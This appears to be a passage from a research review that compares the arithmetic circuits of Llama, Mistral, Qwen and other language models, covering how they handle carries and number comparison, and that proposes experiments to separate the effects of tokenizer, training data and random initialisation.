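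The results for Mistral slightly favour the lookahead. Mistral got all 100 sums with a direct carry from the tens right. If the digits were random, the tens should add up to exactly 10 in about 20 of these sums, and with noise of 0.05, a few of those 20 should have gone wrong. The same comparison in Qwen would show whether it handles carries as Mistral does. We can't tell this from studies that used different models and sums of different lengths.

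### Whether one step and three steps can be one mechanism

The same general procedure can describe Llama 3 and the models with one token per digit. Each model writes the sum one token at a time. For each token, it adds the matching digits of the operands and estimates a carry from the digits to their right. Llama does this in blocks of up to three digits, while Mistral, Gemma and Qwen do it one digit at a time. This explains why a carry through digits that sum to 9, as in 147 + 255, is a problem for Mistral, but is a problem for Llama only when the carry crosses from one token to the next.

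But it leaves out how Llama adds within a block. To answer 402 in one step, Llama has to combine three columns and pass a carry through two of them before it writes anything. Mistral never has to do this in one step, because the earlier digits are already in the text by the time it writes the 0 and the 2. So Llama must have a way to resolve carries inside a block that Mistral doesn't need. That method need not be column addition, since the Clock's circle of period 100 needs no carry.

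The models probably also differ in how they divide the work among neurons. Llama works on the units, tens and hundreds at the same time, so it needs separate neurons or directions for each. A model that writes one digit at a time runs the same layers for every digit, so it could use a single set of neurons to add the hundreds, then the tens, then the units. The 70 to 90 percent of neurons that respond to the hundreds digits in Gemma 2 9B may be such a set, observed while the model is working on the hundreds.

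The two procedures can count as one mechanism only in the abstract sense that both add in blocks and estimate a carry. They aren't the same circuit, because Llama 3 has to do in one step what the other models spread over several. Mistral and Qwen allow a stricter comparison because both write single digits. A researcher could score their neurons at all three steps of 347 + 231 and check whether the neurons that add 3 and 2 at the first step also add 4 and 3 at the second. If they do in both models, Mistral and Qwen share a reusable digit adder that Llama 3 may not have.

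## Qwen, and circuits compared across all three families

Nobody seems to have looked for a shared digit adder in Mistral and Qwen, and there is little evidence on how Qwen adds. Five arXiv searches, for addition in Qwen and for work on all three families together, found only two studies besides the work by Wen and colleagues on carries. One finds circuits for single-digit sums in two small Qwen2.5 models. The other applies one method to Qwen, Llama and Mistral but doesn't compare their circuits. The searches would have missed work published only elsewhere. The closest direct comparison of circuits between families is for a different task, deciding which of two numbers is larger.

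### Sums of single digits in Qwen2.5

In *The Validation Gap*, a peer-reviewed paper from the EMNLP conference, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked why language models overlook mistakes in simple sums. To compare checking a sum with calculating it, they also searched for the circuits that calculate sums in Llama 3.2 3B, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B for mathematics. They did not do this for any Mistral model.

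The prompts were short word problems in eight wordings, cut off after an equation such as "5 + 8 =". Each was paired with a prompt that had different numbers, such as "3 + 9 =". Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the answer. They then added connections, starting with the most important, until the circuit reproduced 99 to 101 percent of the full model's preference for the right answer over the other prompt's answer.

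| Model | Connections in the circuit, by wording | All connections at one token position | Layer that supplied the sum in a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100–300 | 84,715 | 22 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 100–122 | 84,715 | 22 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100–180 | 389,971 | 16 of 28 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 120–240 | 1,592,881 | 24 of 32 |

The circuits look similar in size, but the search started with 100 connections, so it could hardly find a smaller circuit. About a third of the 32 circuits were at or just above this minimum. In those cases the real circuit may be much smaller, and the sizes could differ between models.

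The sums were also very easy. Only 45 ordered pairs of single digits add up to 10 or more, so a model could have memorized them all. The prompts for testing a circuit used the same few sums as the prompts for finding it. The paper describes the task as predicting 13 right after the "=", which is one step for Llama but two for Qwen. Every answer begins with 1, so in Qwen only the second digit depends on the numbers being added. None of the sums has a second column to carry into, so the circuits have no bearing on the carry errors that Wen and colleagues found.

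In all four models, most of the connections are in the higher layers. The last column of the table comes from a test in which Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the calculated sum into an early layer to help the model notice mistakes. They took the sum from layer 22 in the Qwen models and layer 16 in Llama, although all three have 28 layers. The answer also becomes readable at a greater relative depth in Qwen3-4B than in Llama 3 8B, so Qwen may finish adding somewhat later than Llama. This is only a hint, because they chose each layer because it worked in their test, not because it was the first to contain the sum.

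In this study, Qwen and Llama are most clearly alike in how they check sums. All four models have attention heads that respond when two numbers in the text match, whether or not the numbers are correct. If a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, these heads respond to the match. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B both classified only about 12 percent of such cases correctly. The patched heads are in layers 12 and 13 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in layers 4 to 10 in Llama, so heads with the same function can be at quite different depths in the two families.

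A well-known benchmark for finding circuits, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ICML 2025), adds little evidence about Qwen. It includes an arithmetic task with operands of up to two digits and lists the accuracy of four language models, none of them from Mistral. Llama 3.1 8B gets 96 percent of the additions right, Gemma 2 2B 65 percent, Qwen2.5-0.5B 37 percent and GPT-2 Small none. Mueller and colleagues note that a model should generally do a task well before its mechanism is worth analyzing, and by that standard only Llama is a good candidate. The benchmark also scores methods for finding circuits, so even high scores for a Llama circuit and a Qwen circuit wouldn't show that the two are alike.

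### One method on thirteen models

The only study found that covers all three families is a preprint, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026). It investigates why models that can solve "44 + 22 =" often fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The 13 models tested include four sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models from 1 to 8 billion, and Mistral 7B. On 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, median accuracy was 87 percent in digits, 36 percent in English words, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian.

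To find the relevant neurons, de Varda and colleagues paired each problem x with a version x′ in which plus and minus trade places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both and measured how strongly it preferred the first answer to the second. They rescaled this preference to a number M that is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one. Each MLP neuron i at the last token then gets the score

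(aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) · ∂M/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and the derivative, taken on the changed prompt, is the rate at which M changes with it. The score estimates what patching this one neuron would do. The top 1 percent of neurons, averaged over all problems in digits, make up the model's numeric circuit.

The numeric circuit shared more neurons with the circuit for English words than with the circuits for Spanish or Italian words. The overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit, was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of each circuit's neurons are also in the other. Two random selections of 1 percent of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005.

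The models also tended to solve a problem written in words when they used the numeric circuit for it, and for English this link was significant in 12 of the 13 models. To check the approximation, the researchers patched the numeric circuit directly in all 13 models. The link appeared again and was much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

These results suggest that Qwen, Llama and Mistral models each have neurons for arithmetic that they can reuse when the wording changes, as Naganna and colleagues found in Llama. De Varda and colleagues compared circuits only within a model, so the results don't suggest that the neurons do the same thing in each family. They also acknowledge that they can't infer from the circuits which procedure a model uses.

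The method also misses part of the circuit. Both prompts in a pair contain 44 and 22, so a neuron that represents only the operands has the same activation in both and scores zero. The method also scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt, which covers the whole calculation in Llama for answers below 1,000, but only the step for the first digit in Mistral and Qwen.

In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, the team built one numeric circuit from 1,600 problems the model solved and another from 400 it got wrong. The first predicted success on English problems (a correlation of 0.38), but the second didn't (−0.05). Wrong answers may come from different neurons, although the smaller sample also makes the second circuit less reliable.

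A researcher could use the same data to compare families. Each neuron has a list of scores on the same 2,000 problems, so the researcher could look for neurons in Llama and Qwen with similar lists. The match between two sizes of Qwen would show how much similarity to expect within one family.

### Which of two numbers is larger

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), from the peer-reviewed student workshop of the ACL conference, compared the circuits that different model families use to judge whether one number is greater than another. It covered four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct, but no Mistral model. All six got at least 98 percent right on 1,000 prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", where the model has to prefer "Yes" or "No".

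They made a second version of each prompt by swapping the numbers, which reverses the answer, and then patched components from one run into the other. In every model, patching the first token of either number affected the answer. At the last position, they patched each attention head separately. In the table, an effect of 1 would be full restoration. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the strongest head's share of the ten strongest heads' summed effects.

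| Model | Layer of the strongest head | Its effect | Effect of the second strongest | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 16% |

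Bhardia and colleagues describe a detailed circuit in Qwen2.5-3B. Head 12 of layer 20 passes information to heads 5 and 7 of layer 24. Head 5 is the main influence on a neuron in layer 30 that favours "Yes", and head 7 on one in layer 31 that favours "No". Adding a vector along the main direction of either head's output shifted the model's preference steadily and often reversed its answer.

Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before the layer with the strongest head and separate after it. In Llama they were already separate at layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate at layer 18, seven layers before it. They conclude that a few heads create the signal in Qwen, whereas in Llama and Gemma it emerges earlier and many heads contribute.

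The head scores don't support this contrast for Llama. Its strongest head stands out from the rest more than the strongest heads of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B do. Only Gemma's effect is spread over many heads. The plots are also a weak test of when the signal emerges, because they show only the two directions in which the prompts differ most. Qwen could represent the answer several layers earlier in a direction with less variation, where a trained probe might find it.

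The Qwen models also agree less closely than the conclusion implies. The strongest measured connection between two heads has an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, the list of connections features head 6 of layer 22, although head 5 of that layer had the largest effect. The published neuron results cover only the two smallest models. Bhardia and colleagues found no clear set of heads in Llama and Gemma, so they didn't trace connections there and can't rule out that Llama has a branching circuit like Qwen's.

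The models differ in three ways besides family. Llama and Gemma are larger than any of the Qwen models, and they are instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models apparently aren't. Llama also splits 1923 into the tokens 192 and 3. If the numbers are spread evenly from 1000 to 9999, the first token of each number is enough to decide all but about one in 900 cases for Llama. Qwen's first token is a single digit, which is the same in both numbers in one of nine cases.

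Even a well-established difference in this task wouldn't show that Llama and Qwen add differently. A model can compare 1923 with 1987 using only the first digit in which they differ, and it has to produce one of two answers, whereas adding them requires every digit and the carries. In Qwen, attention heads seem to make the comparison, while the models whose addition circuits researchers have studied do most of the adding in their MLP layers. Llama and Qwen could well use different heads to compare numbers but similar neurons to add them. The study does undermine the assumption that models with near-perfect accuracy on the same prompts must have the same circuit.

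### Circuits in small models and code models

Two preprints from 2026, each by a single author, compare models on tasks further from addition. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. None is a LLaMA, Mistral or Qwen model, though both OLMo models have a LLaMA-style design. Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three models, so the tokenizer can't explain differences between them.

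Xu picked groups of heads by what they attend to, replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and measured how much accuracy fell. Ten random groups of heads from the same layers served as a control. Each task had 500 prompts, except continuing a sequence, which had 118. The table gives the most important group Xu identified and the change in accuracy, in percentage points. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.

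| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the gift | previous-token heads (−82) | heads attending to the giver (−32) | heads attending to the recipient (−18) |
| Name a later year | heads attending to the first year (−69) | no group (at most −1) | previous-token heads (−6) |
| Continue a sequence | sequence heads (−38) | sequence heads (−81) | previous-token heads (−58) |
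| Which city a person lives in | heads attending to the city, after filtering (−16) | previous-token heads (−32) | previous-token heads (−38) |

The task of naming a later year is closest to the work on Qwen. All three models solve it 99.6 percent of the time, but removing the five heads that attend most to the first year ruins Pythia's performance and barely affects OLMo's accuracy. The removal still reduces the lead of the right answers over the wrong ones in OLMo, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the heads' role.

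Xu reports that no two of the twelve task-model combinations have the same main group of heads with the same effect size. That standard is too strict, since effect sizes would rarely match exactly even if the mechanism were the same. On the question about cities, OLMo and OLMoE agree on the most important group and have similar losses. The figure for OLMo on sequences is also less specific than it looks, because removing random heads from the same layer caused an average loss of 58 points. The differences on the gift task are harder to dismiss, but without retrained copies of each model as a baseline, we can't tell whether they are larger than the differences between two copies of Pythia.

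*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) separates questions that other comparisons tend to combine. It studies two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam recorded which MLP units were active in every prompt that used it, then removed those that were also active when the word appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. The share of units left shows how much of the activity is specific to the concept. If 1,000 units are active for loops and 800 of them are also active for the word alone, the share is 0.2.

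Largely the same concepts had a high share in both models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both programming languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen also had a burst of active units in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10.

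Some of this may come from the measurement. Wilam counted a unit as active if its value exceeded 0.5 in either model. If values in Qwen's early layers are generally larger, more units there will count as active, regardless of their function. The agreement may also come partly from the programming language rather than the models, since Wilam finds that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. The distinction is still useful for addition, because Llama and Qwen could compute the same quantities, such as the last digit and the carry, but in different layers.

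### Family resemblance and its causes

If all Qwen models compare numbers in the same way, the reason may be their shared background rather than that this is the best or only solution. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share a developer, nearly all of their vocabulary and probably much of their training data, and any of these could make their circuits alike. Wilam makes the same point about code models, where comparing only two models can't show whether the training data, the architecture, the starting point or the course of training explains a difference.

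The studies suggest that no single cause explains the differences between models' circuits. Like Qwen, Gemma 2 reads numbers one digit at a time, but its strongest heads for comparing numbers have far smaller effects than Qwen's. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar web data but depend on different heads in the gift task, though their architectures also differ because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. For addition, the tokenizer is the first cause to test, because Baeumel and colleagues argue that models with single-digit tokens and models with multi-digit tokens have to learn completely different tasks.

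Existing models allow a first test. Llama 2 7B uses single-digit tokens, as Mistral 7B does, and has the same developer as Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 should add more like Mistral if the tokenizer matters most, and more like Llama 3 if the developer's data and training methods matter most. Llama 3 also learned from far more text than Llama 2, so a difference between those two could have causes other than the tokenizer.

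Another simple experiment is possible with Llama 3, because its vocabulary includes the ten single digits. A researcher could feed it 347 as 3, 4 and 7 and check whether it still adds correctly and which neurons it uses. If the same neurons respond as for the single token 347, the difference from Qwen probably lies in how the model reads the number, not in how it adds. If they don't, the result would be harder to interpret, because numbers are rarely split this way in Llama 3's training.

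Separating the causes properly would require training models that differ in one respect at a time. Fu and colleagues did this for number representations but not for addition circuits. A similar experiment on addition could keep one architecture and combine two collections of training text with two tokenizers, one with single-digit tokens and one with tokens of up to three digits. Five random starting points for each combination would give 20 models.

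The researchers would then transplant operands and carries between these models, as described earlier, and see which transplants work. If they work only between models with the same tokenizer, the tokenizer is the cause. If they work only between models trained on the same text, the training data is the cause. If they fail even between models that differ only in their starting weights, chance decides which circuit a model learns. If they work between all 20 models, that would be the best evidence for a universal solution, at least within that architecture, and the next step would be to repeat the experiment with another architecture.
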